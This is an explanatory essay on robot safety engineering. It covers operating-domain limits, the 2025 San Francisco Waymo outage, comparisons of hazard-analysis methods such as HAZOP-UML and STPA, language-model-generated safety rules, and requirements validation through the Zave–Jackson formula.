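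Restricting a robot's operating conditions removes whole groups of hazards at once. The robot waiter's designers assumed a single flat floor, cups with lids, and a bar table that would drain away spilt drinks. Assuming a flat floor removes falls down stairs from the analysis, and the draining table means that a cup knocked over at the bar does not make the café floor slippery. The restrictions also let testers spend their time on conditions the robot will meet.

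Bounding a robot's environment also makes it easier to argue that the robot is safe. Harper and Caleb-Solly note that a risk calculation is valid only if the list of contributing hazards is complete, which is doubtful when the environment is unbounded. Under British law, a developer can also defend itself by showing that the cause of a harm was outside the scope of its undertaking, but this is difficult to show if the robot may go anywhere.

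The reply is good, and it is nearly a full answer for the driverless railway. It has worked less well on city streets, as events in San Francisco showed in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too. Many of Waymo's cars in the city, which numbered about 1,000, stopped at junctions or in the middle of them with their hazard lights flashing.

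Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion.

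At a later hearing, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 cars stalled, but there were only about 1,000 in the city, so this is more likely to be a count of stoppages. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation where the outage began.

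Limited staffing could cause this even if every car followed its instructions. Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to help its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Suppose that each of the 1,500 cars in other cities needs one minute of help an hour, which keeps 25 people busy. The remaining 45 people can give each of the roughly 1,000 cars in San Francisco 2.7 minutes an hour. If each of those cars needs three minutes, the queue for help grows for as long as the outage lasts. These times are invented, but they show how a rule such as "ask when unsure" can be safe for one car and still fail when a thousand cars need help at once.

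People disagree about what went wrong. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, and that most pulled over and parked. In its account, Waymo mentions the backlog but not a lost connection. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that it looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed regulators for requiring a connection, because he thought the cars could have pulled over without one.

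The outage supports step 2 only in part. Power cuts are familiar, and San Francisco had already complained about Cruise's stranded cars blocking emergency crews, so the harm was documented. The missing piece seems to have been how one could lead to the other, through a help desk that could not keep up. Even that has precedents outside the car industry, because telephone companies know that too many simultaneous calls can overload a system. But an engineer looking through records of road accidents would not have come across that experience.

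### Where the restriction gives way

The outage exposes three weaknesses in relying on an operational design domain. The most basic is that people write the description and can leave conditions out, just as they can leave hazards out of a list. They could include "dark traffic signals" without specifying how many, for how long, or what else might fail with them. One fire took out the lights and the phones together. An earthquake could do that and also block the roads. Koopman told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. The waiter's designers made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when they assumed a flat floor with no stairs, even though one of the places they had in mind for the robot was a home.

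A robot must also notice when it is leaving its domain, which is easy only when the limit is something like a line on a map. A car at a dark junction sees the same thing whether one signal has failed or a third of the city has lost power. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages, which no car could have gathered from its own sensors. Engineers can add software that detects unfamiliar inputs, but a dark traffic light was a familiar input. Noticing is also not enough if the robot cannot get out of the situation safely. A car that stops in a junction because it cannot handle the conditions may block an ambulance.

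The world inside the domain can also change while the domain's description stays the same. In San Francisco, Waymo's own growth was part of that change. Its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, and after the outage it said that it was adjusting them to its current scale. The cars had also become obstacles to one another, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Freeing them might mean moving particular cars first, which is hard to arrange if the company's system treats each car as independent. Topcu and colleagues hold that an argument for a robot's safety is useful only in the context it was made for, and should adapt as the context changes.

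During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, an order that *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) links to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. That same week, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell,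 2026).

Holidays, roadworks and floods are ordinary conditions, and any list based on human driving would include them. These incidents come from news reports, which cover the failures and not the many times the cars coped, so they don't show how often the cars fail. They do suggest that someone can list a condition and still know little about how it will affect a fleet of driverless electric cars.

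In most of these cases, the company or the state responded by narrowing the operating domain, for an evening or indefinitely. Keeping robotaxis off the freeway does prevent them from hitting road workers there, but the restrictions came after the problems had started. Restrictions can also remove a useful service, since robotaxis that shut down during a flood cannot help people leave the area.

### Robots with no fixed job

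Some makers want to sell robots that will do whatever their owners ask around the house, using a large learned model to turn each request into movements. Robotaxis do only one job, so their record is of little use for predicting how these robots will fare. Dogramadzi and colleagues observed in 2014 that developers were testing personal robots in mock homes after removing most of the hazards of real ones, so there was little household experience to draw on then either.

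Engineers can separate mission tasks from non-mission tasks only if they know the mission in advance. The Bristol team could list the robot waiter's tasks before asking what they had left out. A general-purpose household robot gets its missions from its owner, one instruction at a time, after the engineers have finished designing it. A cup on the floor that was an obstacle while the robot carried laundry becomes part of the mission when the owner says "tidy up".

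Dogramadzi and colleagues predicted that non-mission interactions would grow rapidly with the number of tasks and environments, until finding them all by hand would take too much work to be practical. Suppose an analyst spends five minutes on each pairing of a task with a thing the robot might meet. Five tasks and 50 things make 250 pairs, or about 21 hours of work. Two hundred tasks and 500 things make 100,000 pairs, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. These estimates leave out dangers that arise only when two things are present together, such as a wet floor and a toddler.

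As a solution, the team suggested a robot that identifies new features of its surroundings while it works and develops its own ways of dealing with them safely. Large learned models may be a step in that direction. A model trained on a vast number of pictures can probably recognise a guide dog, or snow on grass, without a requirement to do so. This is a serious objection to the worry that lists of requirements are incomplete, because a robot can have abilities that are not covered by any requirement.

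The list of requirements can still have gaps. If nobody has written a requirement about guide dogs, nobody has decided what the robot should do when it meets one, and tests based on the requirements won't check how it behaves. Training data can have gaps as well. Harper and Caleb-Solly warn that a systematic omission from the training examples is likely to show up in the machine's behaviour. Broader training may have closed many such gaps since they wrote this in 2021, but a robot's owner has no easy way to find out which ones remain.

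Some requirements hold whatever the owner asks the robot to do. It must not fall on anyone, block the way out in a fire or run over the cat. These are all non-mission tasks, so for a general-purpose robot they may be the requirements that engineers can best specify in advance. Turning them into a design is harder. The robot waiter's designers could ignore the difference between hot and cold drinks because every drink came in a lidded cup or a bottle. But in a kitchen, a safe walking speed depends on whether the robot is carrying a glass of water or a pan of hot oil.

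## What hazard analysis can and cannot find

Engineers use hazard-analysis methods to help them think of things such as hot oil, dark traffic lights and guide dogs. In these methods, a team goes through a design piece by piece with a fixed set of prompts. Step 3 of the argument is that analysts find mainly what their method points them to. This would do no harm if some method pointed to everything, because the list of requirements could then be complete.

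### Every category and every instance

A hazard analysis has category completeness if the analysts have considered every category in a chosen classification, and instance completeness if they have found every specific hazard the robot could meet. Harper and Caleb-Solly want analysts to be able to show that they have considered every category of environmental feature, but accept that showing they have identified every instance may not be feasible.

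A hazard analysis can cover every type of hazard if the types are defined so that logically nothing falls outside them. For example, anything in a care home either moves or stays still, and anything that moves does so either purposefully or not. But engineers have to find the specific hazards within each type from their own knowledge and intuition. A walking stick lying across a doorway belongs under "stationary", but somebody still has to think of it. Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that nobody can formally guarantee a full list of hazards when neither the robot's surroundings nor its working life has a definite limit.

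A complete set of categories can also be useless. "Staircases" and "everything else" cover every case but do little to help analysts find hazards. Dogramadzi and colleagues had to add a similar catch-all, "other features", to close gaps between the categories in one part of their method, and they admit that it gives analysts no positive guidance. The value of a set of categories depends on which hazards it brings to mind, and finding that out takes a trial.

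Engineers want hazard categories to be complete partly for legal reasons. In Britain, a developer whose robot injures someone can defend itself by showing that the harm was not foreseeable. Harper and Caleb-Solly take "foreseeable" to cover whatever a suitably qualified safety engineer could plausibly have identified. The developer therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the skill of its own analysts, such as a fully worked classification. But Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that guide words can look so complete that manufacturers wrongly believe their hazard assessment is complete too.

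### A guide robot near a staircase

The care-home robot that a Bristol student designed is a convenient example for comparing methods. It waits at a standby point until a resident calls, asks where the resident wants to go, and leads the way along a path planned on its built-in map. The resident rests a hand on top of the robot, where touch sensors detect whether the two are keeping pace. The robot has wheels and cannot climb stairs. Suppose its route to the dining room passes the top of a staircase.

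Apart from the student's own worksheet, the entries below are invented to show what each method would lead analysts to write.

### HAZOP guide words

HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability", comes from the chemical industry. Analysts combine a process parameter, such as temperature or flow, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late". "More" with "temperature" means overheating, and "reverse" with "flow" means the product runs backwards. For each plausible combination, the analysts record causes, consequences and safeguards.

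For the guide robot, the parameters might be its speed, its direction and the signal from a sensor that detects the floor ahead. Combining "more" with "speed" gives an entry in which the robot pulls ahead near the top of the stairs and the resident loses their balance. "No" with "floor signal" could mean that the robot drives over the edge. "Reverse" with "direction" might prompt someone to ask what happens if the robot backs away from a blocked corridor towards stairs that none of its sensors face.

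These entries are useful, but the staircase appears in them only as the place where a deviation does damage. Losing the floor signal in the middle of a corridor would hurt nobody. The analysts therefore need to know about the staircase already, and the Bristol team had the same difficulty with its robot waiter. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes a related problem. The whole HAZOP study depends on which parameters the team chooses, and the method has no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field.

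### HAZOP-UML

Guiochet takes the parameters from diagrams of how people will use the robot, drawn in UML (Unified Modeling Language), which software engineers commonly use to describe systems. A use case describes one service, with the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages and physical contacts between person and robot in order. A state machine shows the robot's modes and what makes it switch between them. Analysts apply guide words to every element of these diagrams.

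One use case for the guide robot would be "escort the resident to the destination", with the precondition that the robot is on the floor its map shows. The guide word "other than", applied to a condition, means that the software judges the condition true when it is false, or the reverse. The analyst might record that a cleaner has taken the robot up in the lift, and that its map shows a corridor where this floor has stairs. One message in the sequence diagram is the change in pressure when the resident lets go. The guide word "no", applied to this message, means that the robot fails to register the change and keeps moving, while the resident wanders towards the stairs alone.

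Guiochet's example is a robotic walking frame for care homes, developed in a French project called MIRAS. The robot also helps patients stand up, and a precondition for this is that it is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this precondition means that the robot is not in front of the patient, and she falls when she pulls herself up on it. The standing-up service has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, which gives 54 possible deviations to consider.

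Guiochet reports on MIRAS and two other projects, PHRIENDS and SAPHARI, which involved mobile robots with arms in factories. In each project, one newly trained analyst did most of the work, a colleague reviewed it, and robotics and domain experts checked the results. The totals below combine use cases and sequence diagrams.

| Project | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Deviations leading to a recommendation | Hazards listed |
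|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| MIRAS | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| SAPHARI | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Each analysis took less than half a month of one person's time, so the method is practical. The results also seem to depend heavily on the analyst. The PHRIENDS analyst made sense of 45% of the deviations and the SAPHARI analyst only 6%, although the robots did similar work. Different diagrams may explain part of the gap, but Guiochet accepts that analysts can interpret the same guide word differently. The SAPHARI analyst nevertheless listed more hazards.

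On MIRAS, Guiochet compared the HAZOP-UML results with those of an earlier kind of analysis, in which a safety analyst and robotics experts had looked for hazards together in a workshop. HAZOP-UML found every hazard on the workshop's list and added others, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency and a patient falling with a late alarm or none. The analyst reached the patient-fall hazard from dozens of separate deviations.

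This supports step 3, since analysts using a different method found different hazards, but it is not a strong test. Guiochet developed HAZOP-UML, and he does not describe any precaution to keep the HAZOP-UML analyst from knowing what the workshop had found. If the analyst did know, we would expect the longer list to contain the shorter one. The counts also depend on what analysts decide to treat as one hazard. In MIRAS, they separated falls that the robot caused from falls that it did not.

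Guiochet writes that no single technique can find all hazards, and that his diagrams and tables leave out the conditions in which a task takes place, such as lighting. Lighting could matter a great deal at the top of a staircase in the evening.

### Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis

Analysts using the Bristol laboratory's method go through three groups of things in the robot's surroundings:

- Environmental features are the fixed background and its conditions, including areas, floor surfaces, walls, light and temperature.
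- Obstacles and simple objects are things without a purpose of their own. Analysts sort them by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and sort the volumes by whether they move or can be moved.
- Agents act purposefully. They include people, animals, other robots and automatic machines.

For each thing, analysts ask how the robot will interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, what harm could follow and what would prevent it.

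The student's list for the care home has "staircase" among the areas and "edges of staircases" among the linear obstacles, so the method gave the student two chances to consider stairs. In the staircase worksheet, the robot fails to notice the stairs or mistakes them for a wall. It may then fall, be damaged, hit the user, or burn someone with a wheel that keeps spinning on the spot. The remedies include a baby gate, a floor-facing sensor, an automatic stop, a warning sign, user training, and building a care home without stairs.

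That entry does not mention that the resident could fall down the stairs with the robot, although the design has an elderly person holding on to it. The student considered the right category and found the right object but missed what is probably the worst outcome. A care worker would probably have spotted it. Dogramadzi and colleagues say that some of the student's entries seem to rest on assumptions an expert might challenge, and recommend a team that includes people who know the setting.

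The other early trials were short tutorials at a workshop in September 2011. Researchers with no training in hazard analysis used the method on a search-and-rescue robot in a collapsed building. They identified burning rooms and the edge of a vertical drop as hazards, and suggested fitting the robot with hooks, or with an explosive bolt to anchor it before it fell. Participants said the method made them consider things they might otherwise have missed. But they filled in the worksheets in a muddled order, and the group working on the robot waiter needed help from the method's developers and ignored one column. A lack of rescue expertise hampered the later analysis of the search-and-rescue robot.

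These trials show that people can use the method, but they give little evidence of how much it misses, because none had a comparison group or a complete worksheet. Harper and Caleb-Solly also report positive reactions from later workshops, mostly from robotics students and academics rather than safety engineers. They concede that nobody derived the categories from first principles, so there is no proof that even the set of categories is complete. The shapes come from how things look to a camera, which is an awkward basis for classifying a gas leak or a clean glass door. Harper and Caleb-Solly looked for a firmer basis in ontology, the formal study of what kinds of things exist, but found no existing scheme with all the properties they needed.

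### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start by drawing a diagram of which people and components give commands, which receive them, and what information comes back. In the care home, staff load the map, the resident chooses a destination, and the robot's software commands the wheels. Each command is a control action, and analysts ask when it would be unsafe.

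The types of unsafe control action below follow the STPA worksheet in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues.

| How the command could be unsafe | Entry for "stop" near the staircase |
|---|---|
| Not given | The robot drives over the top step with the resident holding on |
| Given when it should not be | The robot halts abruptly on the landing, and the resident trips over it |
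| Given too early | The resident thinks the journey is over, lets go and walks on towards the stairs |
| Given too late | The front wheels are already over the edge |
| Given for the wrong duration or in the wrong order | The brakes release too soon, and the robot rolls forward |

Analysts then look for causes, such as an outdated map or a floor sensor that cannot tell a dark stair carpet from a level floor.

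STPA is very good at covering dangerous situations that analysts haven't thought of. The unsafe action "the robot does not stop when it approaches a drop" covers both an open lift shaft and the edge of a loading bay, and it leads directly to a requirement that the robot stop before any drop. But the possible causes of a missed stop are open-ended, and STPA's control diagram can have gaps. For example, a cleaner who takes the robot to another floor can make its map unreliable, but analysts may not think of cleaners as controlling anything. Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA includes all potential causal factors is believable if they mean categories of factor, but much less so if they mean every instance.

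Guiochet has reservations about STPA because it represents people as controllers, which he thinks is an unclear way to describe human-robot interaction, and because it does not model the scenarios in which that interaction occurs.

All four methods produced sensible entries, but the example favours them because it started with the staircase. Only the environmental survey would have prompted analysts to look for one. The other methods could have led to it if someone had pictured the actual route while working through the prompts.

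### The same analysts with four methods

In 2021, Hassall and colleagues at the University of Queensland compared STPA with three other methods. The first, preliminary hazard analysis, is a guided discussion of what could go wrong. In the second, FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis), analysts consider how each component of a system could fail. In the third, SAfER, they consider how operators might reach decisions, for example by guessing, copying a colleague or following the written procedure.

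Hassall and colleagues held a one-day workshop on each of three cases: self-driving haul trucks at a surface mine, automated coal cutting underground, and a remotely operated coal-processing plant. Each workshop had eight or nine participants from the industry, who spent about 75 minutes on each hazard analysis method. The researchers report that every method "identified similar information".

That is the best evidence here against step 3, because it suggests that people find much the same hazards whatever method they use. But it is hard to tell, because the same people used all four methods on the same day, and the workshop timetable listed the methods in the same order (preliminary analysis, FMECA, SAfER, then STPA). Participants could repeat hazards they had already found with an earlier method. The cases were also hypothetical, so nobody could check the lists against accidents at a real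 mine.

The participants' ratings don't settle the matter either. On a scale of one to five, mean effectiveness ran from 3.70 for FMECA to 3.96 for SAfER, with STPA at 3.83 and preliminary analysis at 3.78. Preliminary analysis was the easiest to learn, at 3.78, and STPA the hardest, at 3.25. The researchers measured agreement with an entropy ratio,

−Σ P ln P / ln 5,

where P is the share of participants who chose each of the five ratings. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the ratings are spread evenly. Multiplying the ratios for effectiveness and ease of learning gave 0.59 for SAfER and 0.26 for preliminary analysis, so participants agreed least about the method they rated most effective. The team also lacks post-workshop surveys from the haulage case, and no group completed a full SAfER analysis.

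Participants found preliminary analysis familiar and suited to a broad first look, but it relied on people who knew the system's history, which made it hard to use on a new system. They thought FMECA suited equipment failures but struggled to apply it to people working with machines. They liked STPA's control diagram because drawing it together gave the team a shared understanding. Hassall and colleagues conclude that no method was effective enough alone and suggest combining parts of several.

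None of these studies is the fair trial that step 3 needs, which would use separate teams and later check their findings against what happened in operation. Hassall and colleagues also screened more than 600 papers on hazard analysis, kept 20, and described the comparisons between traditional and newer methods as "quite equivocal".

So step 3 is probably too strong. A method influences what analysts notice, as the robot waiter and the walking frame both illustrate, but what they know about the place seems to matter at least as much. The list of requirements would still be incomplete, because a team with a good method and no rescue experience will miss hazards a firefighter would see.

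### Models that suggest hazards

Engineers can now ask a language model to supply instances. Given the Bristol categories and a description of a care home, a model could produce hundreds in a few minutes, including some that a tired team would miss. It could also supply some of the absent firefighter's knowledge, since people have written a great deal about rescue work. This would not guarantee instance completeness, because even a long list can leave instances out. Engineers would also have to remove the entries that make no sense for their robot.

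In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had models generate safety rules for robots. The paper deals with common-sense limits, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, which the researchers say are hard to list exhaustively.

The researchers start with ordinary home and office scenes, filmed by robots and by people wearing cameras. A model that handles pictures and text proposes a dangerous change to the scene, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then generates several situations for the new picture. For each situation, it writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, and rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. In another part of the project, the researchers have the model turn hospital injury reports into short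 scenes, such as a man slicing carrots without the guard on his slicer.

The resulting ASIMOV benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions and 1,140 human labels. The researchers also collect the rules into a "constitution", a plain-English list that they put at the start of a model's prompt. They then test whether the model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. With the best generated constitution, it agreed 84.3% of the time, more than with human-written rules or with none. Automatic rewriting raised the agreement rate for one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, and tended to make the rules more general.

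An error rate of about one in six would be far too high for a kitchen robot, although the researchers generated their scenes with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models probably do better. The content of the rules matters more for the argument. In one example, the model rejects an instruction for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on, citing a rule that it should identify and address potential hazards, particularly those involving fire or electricity. As a requirement, this adds little to the original goal of preventing harm, and the rejection depends mostly on the model's own knowledge of stoves.

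The part of the benchmark that uses injury reports restates recorded paths to harm by design, rather than finding new ones. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, whose injury scenarios do the same because they come from hospital reports and their diagnostic codes. Other scenarios test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. The sources are continuously updated, so new kinds of injury can enter the benchmark, but only after somebody has been hurt. Restating recorded paths is still worthwhile, because hospital records surely contain many falls on stairs by elderly people, which the student's staircase worksheet left out.

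The altered pictures are more likely to show something new, because a model can combine things that no accident report has combined. But most of those things are familiar. In one published example, a chainsaw is added to a table and someone tells the robot to swing it around, a danger people could recognize without a new method.

Asking the model whether an instruction is undesirable also misses many paths to harm. "Take me to the dining room" is a good instruction, but the robot can still cause harm at the staircase while carrying it out, because its map is old or it stops too late. Likewise, the software in the Uber car in Tempe lost track of how a pedestrian was moving, though nobody had given the car a dangerous instruction.

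Researchers could test whether generated rules add anything by comparing them with a list that an experienced team made for the same robot, and checking which better anticipated the robot's later accidents and near misses. Measuring agreement with human labels would not answer this question, because a model can agree with people about every danger they recognise without finding any that they missed. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised work, which also requires knowledge of the particular field. This is consistent with the Bristol team's work.

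### The case for standard methods

A good deal of evidence supports the expectation in the University of York's guidance that standard approaches will usually be adequate. The Bristol team used ordinary guide words to derive useful requirements for the robot waiter's arm. Every method above produced sensible entries for the staircase. The Queensland participants rated the most familiar method nearly as effective as the newest. Once somebody knows about the stairs, engineers can write the requirement "stop before any drop" and break it down as they would for any other machine.

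But the expectation concerns specification, and under the same guidance engineers define high-level requirements from their understanding of how hazards may arise. This assumes they have that understanding, which step 3 gives reason to doubt. The guidance is only a few sentences long and offers no evidence on this point. It is probably right about a guide robot in a building that the analysts have walked through with the staff, and least reliable for a robot doing a job that nobody has done before.

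### Probative blindness

A hazard analysis that finds a new danger is useful. One that finds nothing new is harder to judge, because the robot may be safe or the analysts may have looked in the wrong place. Rae, McDermid, Alexander and Nicholson named this problem in the title of a 2014 paper, *Probative Blindness*. Evidence is probative if it helps to prove or disprove something. Safety work suffers from probative blindness if it could not have changed anyone's beliefs about the robot's safety, whether or not the robot was safe.

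Probability theory makes the idea precise. Suppose a team thinks it equally likely that the guide robot does or does not have a serious hazard missing from its list. It carries out another analysis, which finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that nothing is missing are multiplied by

P(finds nothing | nothing is missing) / P(finds nothing | something is missing).

If these probabilities are, to use invented figures, 95% and 90%, the team's confidence should rise only from 50% to 51%. If a better analysis lowered the second probability to 30%, their confidence should rise to 76%. The worksheets might be equally long and look the same in both cases.

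Having an entry in every category makes it easy to overlook a missing hazard. A diligent team can put something in every row for any building, so a full worksheet is only weak evidence that no hazard is missing. Osborne and colleagues ran a longer analysis as a check on their delivery robots, but it used the same task diagrams as the shorter one, so it could not have revealed anything missing from them.

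The Bristol laboratory's first survey of the robot waiter's surroundings was more informative because it revealed dangers missing from the description of the robot's task. Spending a morning on a real landing with a care worker might have added nothing to the student's staircase worksheet for the guide robot, but it could have shown that the worksheet was wrong.

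## Verification, validation and what requirements-based testing shows

If the care-home analysts miss the staircase, testers who work from their list will probably never take the guide robot near one. Step 4 of the argument is the general claim that requirements-based testing checks the robot against the list. How far this holds depends on which requirements the testers use and what they do with them, even though it sounds true by definition.

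### The right product

Software engineers often explain verification with the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation with "Am I building the right product?", as worded in course slides from UC Irvine. The slides also quote definitions that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1984. Under these definitions, verification is determining whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation is evaluating the software at the end of development to ensure that it complies with the software requirements.

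Boehm's definition of validation does not quite match the question of whether engineers are building the right product, because "requirements" can mean either a document or what people need. The courier in the snow may have met its documented requirements. Pezze and Young avoid this ambiguity in a textbook chapter by describing verification as checking consistency between descriptions at adjacent levels of detail, such as a design and its specification, and validation as judging whether the system satisfies its intended purpose. Engineers can compare two descriptions at a desk, but they have to find out about the world to judge whether a system satisfies its purpose.

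### Jackson and Zave's formula

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave explain what that second comparison involves. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the machine, a programmed computer, from its environment. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers. The customer wants the lift to come when somebody presses a button, which is a wish about the environment. Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

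The machine and the environment interact only through events and states they share. A lift controller, for example, can switch the motor on and read a sensor that detects when the car is near a floor. It can't directly control the car's position, and can bring the car to a floor only because of physical properties of motors and shafts that the software doesn't determine.

An engineer therefore needs three descriptions:

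- R, the requirement, is a condition in the environment that people want to be true.
- D, the domain assumptions, covers what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. (Jackson writes E, for "environment assertion".)
- S, the specification, is what the machine must do where it meets the environment.

They should fit together as follows:

D, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from D and S. Jackson stresses that an engineer must be able to deduce R with no further knowledge of the environment. If the deduction works only after somebody adds "the ground grips well", D was incomplete. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler teach the formula to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" (*A reference model for requirements engineering*, 2023).

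In Jackson's lift, the sensor for a floor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after its motor switches off. If the controller switches off the motor when the sensor turns on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car rises 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor, and a passenger may trip on the step. The controller has still done what S requires, but D is no longer true.

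Verification checks the machine against S. Validation also has to establish that D is true and that R is what people need. Even a sensible R can be wrong. For example, Alexander and colleagues give a high-level requirement that forbids the robot to touch anyone while moving above a certain speed. A courier robot that slowly pinned a pedestrian against a wall would satisfy it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy recommends involving a range of people in validation, because they may disagree about what is safe enough. It also recommends using simulation to show them the behaviour the requirements specify.

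D is usually harder to check than R. Jackson points out that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. D must also describe the environment after the machine starts working in it, and he says that changes to traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, if pedestrians learn that courier robots always stop, some may start walking out in front of them. An assumption about how much warning a robot gets could then become false within a year of its introduction.

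Engineers may also be tempted to assume too much, because stronger assumptions make R easier to deduce. If D includes "nobody crosses except at a crosswalk", an engineer can deduce that a car is safe without giving it any way to predict other crossings. The deduction would be valid, but the car could still hit someone crossing elsewhere, as Uber's test car did when it killed a woman in Tempe.

Logic cannot show whether an assumption about the environment is true, so someone has to know that environment. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, reports that validating requirements depends heavily on such knowledge. Jackson recommends studying the environment carefully and discussing the assumptions with experts in it. The Bristol team lacked this expert help when it analysed a rescue robot.

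### The braking requirement on snow

The courier's derived requirement to command full braking within 0.1 seconds of detecting an object 2 seconds away shows what can happen when nobody writes D down. Suppose the courier is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so the object is 20 metres ahead, and the brakes act as soon as they receive the command. The table applies the earlier formula for stopping distance, vt + v²/(2μg), to different surfaces and delays.

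| Friction coefficient | Delay before the command | Test of the derived requirement | Distance needed to stop | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (dry road) | 0.1 s | Pass | 8.3 m | Stops with 11.7 m to spare |
| 0.2 (snow) | 0.1 s | Pass | 26.5 m | Hits the object at about 5.0 m/s |
| 0.2 (snow) | None | Pass | 25.5 m | Hits the object at about 4.6 m/s |
| 0.7 (dry road) | 0.5 s | Fail | 12.3 m | Stops with 7.7 m to spare |

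The friction values are illustrative assumptions. The measured delay is the same on snow as on a dry road, so the courier passes the test on both. On snow, it would hit almost as hard even if its electronics had no delay. On the dry road, it would still stop easily if the delay were five times as long as the requirement allows. So at this speed, passing the test is neither enough to avoid the collision nor always necessary.

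By the same formula, the courier needs a friction coefficient of at least about 0.27 to stop within 20 metres. If D includes the missing assumption that the coefficient is at least 0.27, an engineer can deduce that the courier will stop before it reaches the object. At 20 metres per second the minimum doubles to about 0.54, although the derived requirement does not include speed.

If the assumption were written down, reviewers could question it. A road engineer who reads "at least 0.27" can ask where the ground might be more slippery than that, but a reviewer who reads only a delay of 0.1 seconds has no particular reason to think about the ground.

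Better software may not be enough either. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No controller can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because it cannot tell passengers apart. The customer would have to change the environment first. Similarly, the courier cannot measure the verge's grip until its wheels are on the verge. Its designers could fit a sensor that detects snow from a distance, lower the top speed or forbid the robot to leave the road, but rewriting the braking command would not help.

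### Three meanings of requirements-based testing

People who recommend requirements-based testing do not all mean the same thing. Alexander and colleagues take three meanings from a book on software testing by Cem Kaner, James Bach and Bret Pettichord:

- Coverage means testing everything that the requirements document lists.
- Looking for potential problems means testing for any way in which each requirement might not be met.
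- Evaluation means using the requirements to decide whether a test has passed or failed.

For the braking requirement, coverage would mean running at least one test in which an object appears 2 seconds ahead. A tester looking for potential problems might overload the computer, drain the battery or present two objects at once to see whether the braking command ever comes late. Evaluation would mean comparing the measured delay with the 0.1-second limit.

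None of this would lead a tester to try snow, because snow does not delay the command. Testers who start from the high-level requirement would look for "any way in which the robot might come to hit a person", which covers snow, lifelike statues and a child with a sledge. They are still working from a requirement, but they are free to look for dangers that the derived requirements leave out.

So step 4 is nearly true by definition for derived requirements, but not for high-level ones. A search that starts from the high-level requirement can still miss snow, because the testers have to think of it or have a systematic way of finding it. Alexander and colleagues propose such a search, in which the robot is judged against the high-level safety requirements and a measure of situation coverage guides the choice of situations to test.

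Engineers break high-level safety requirements down into smaller ones because the high-level ones can take too long to test directly. Leahy and colleagues use the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of driving on major highways in daylight. Checking this directly through real driving would mean putting unverified cars on the road for a long time. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than a year to complete a million hours, and even then the testers would expect only about one accident from a car that just missed the target. Measuring the delay of a braking command takes a few minutes, but it supports a narrower conclusion.

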